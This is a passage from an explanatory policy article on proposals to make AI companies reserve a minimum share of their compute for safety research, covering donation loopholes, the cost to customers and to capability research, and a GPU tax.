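The AI Futures Project would let companies count compute they donate to outside safety non-profits towards the minimum. Since donation is optional, a company could give nothing, or give only to groups unlikely to criticise it. A stricter rule could require companies to donate part of the minimum and let an independent body choose the recipients.

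Even a small share of a large AI data centre's computing power would be a lot for safety research groups. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s. One per cent of that would be about twice as much as Isambard-AI has. The rule could also let companies count supervised access to unreleased models as part of their contribution.

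### Who would bear the cost

Companies would try to pass on the cost of a safety minimum, but how much customers paid would depend on where the compute came from. In Gan's main example, customers' share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, a loss of more than a fifth, so they would probably face higher prices or tighter usage limits.

The AI Futures Project's proposal would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Even if free users also counted towards the minimum, the company would probably have to use much more of its compute to serve customers, which should lower prices but would leave less for capability research. By Gan's square-root formula, cutting capability research's share from 50% to 5% would slow it by 68%, and customers would wait much longer for better models.

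Chip sellers would probably pass a GPU tax on to all buyers, including safety researchers. A 1% tax on a $27,000 H200 would be $270, or less than a cent per hour over four years of constant use. It would add about $300 to the $164,000 bill for a project the size of *Alignment Pretraining*. At a rate like the 25% January tariff, Congress would need to exempt research or ensure that researchers got more back in grants than they paid in tax.
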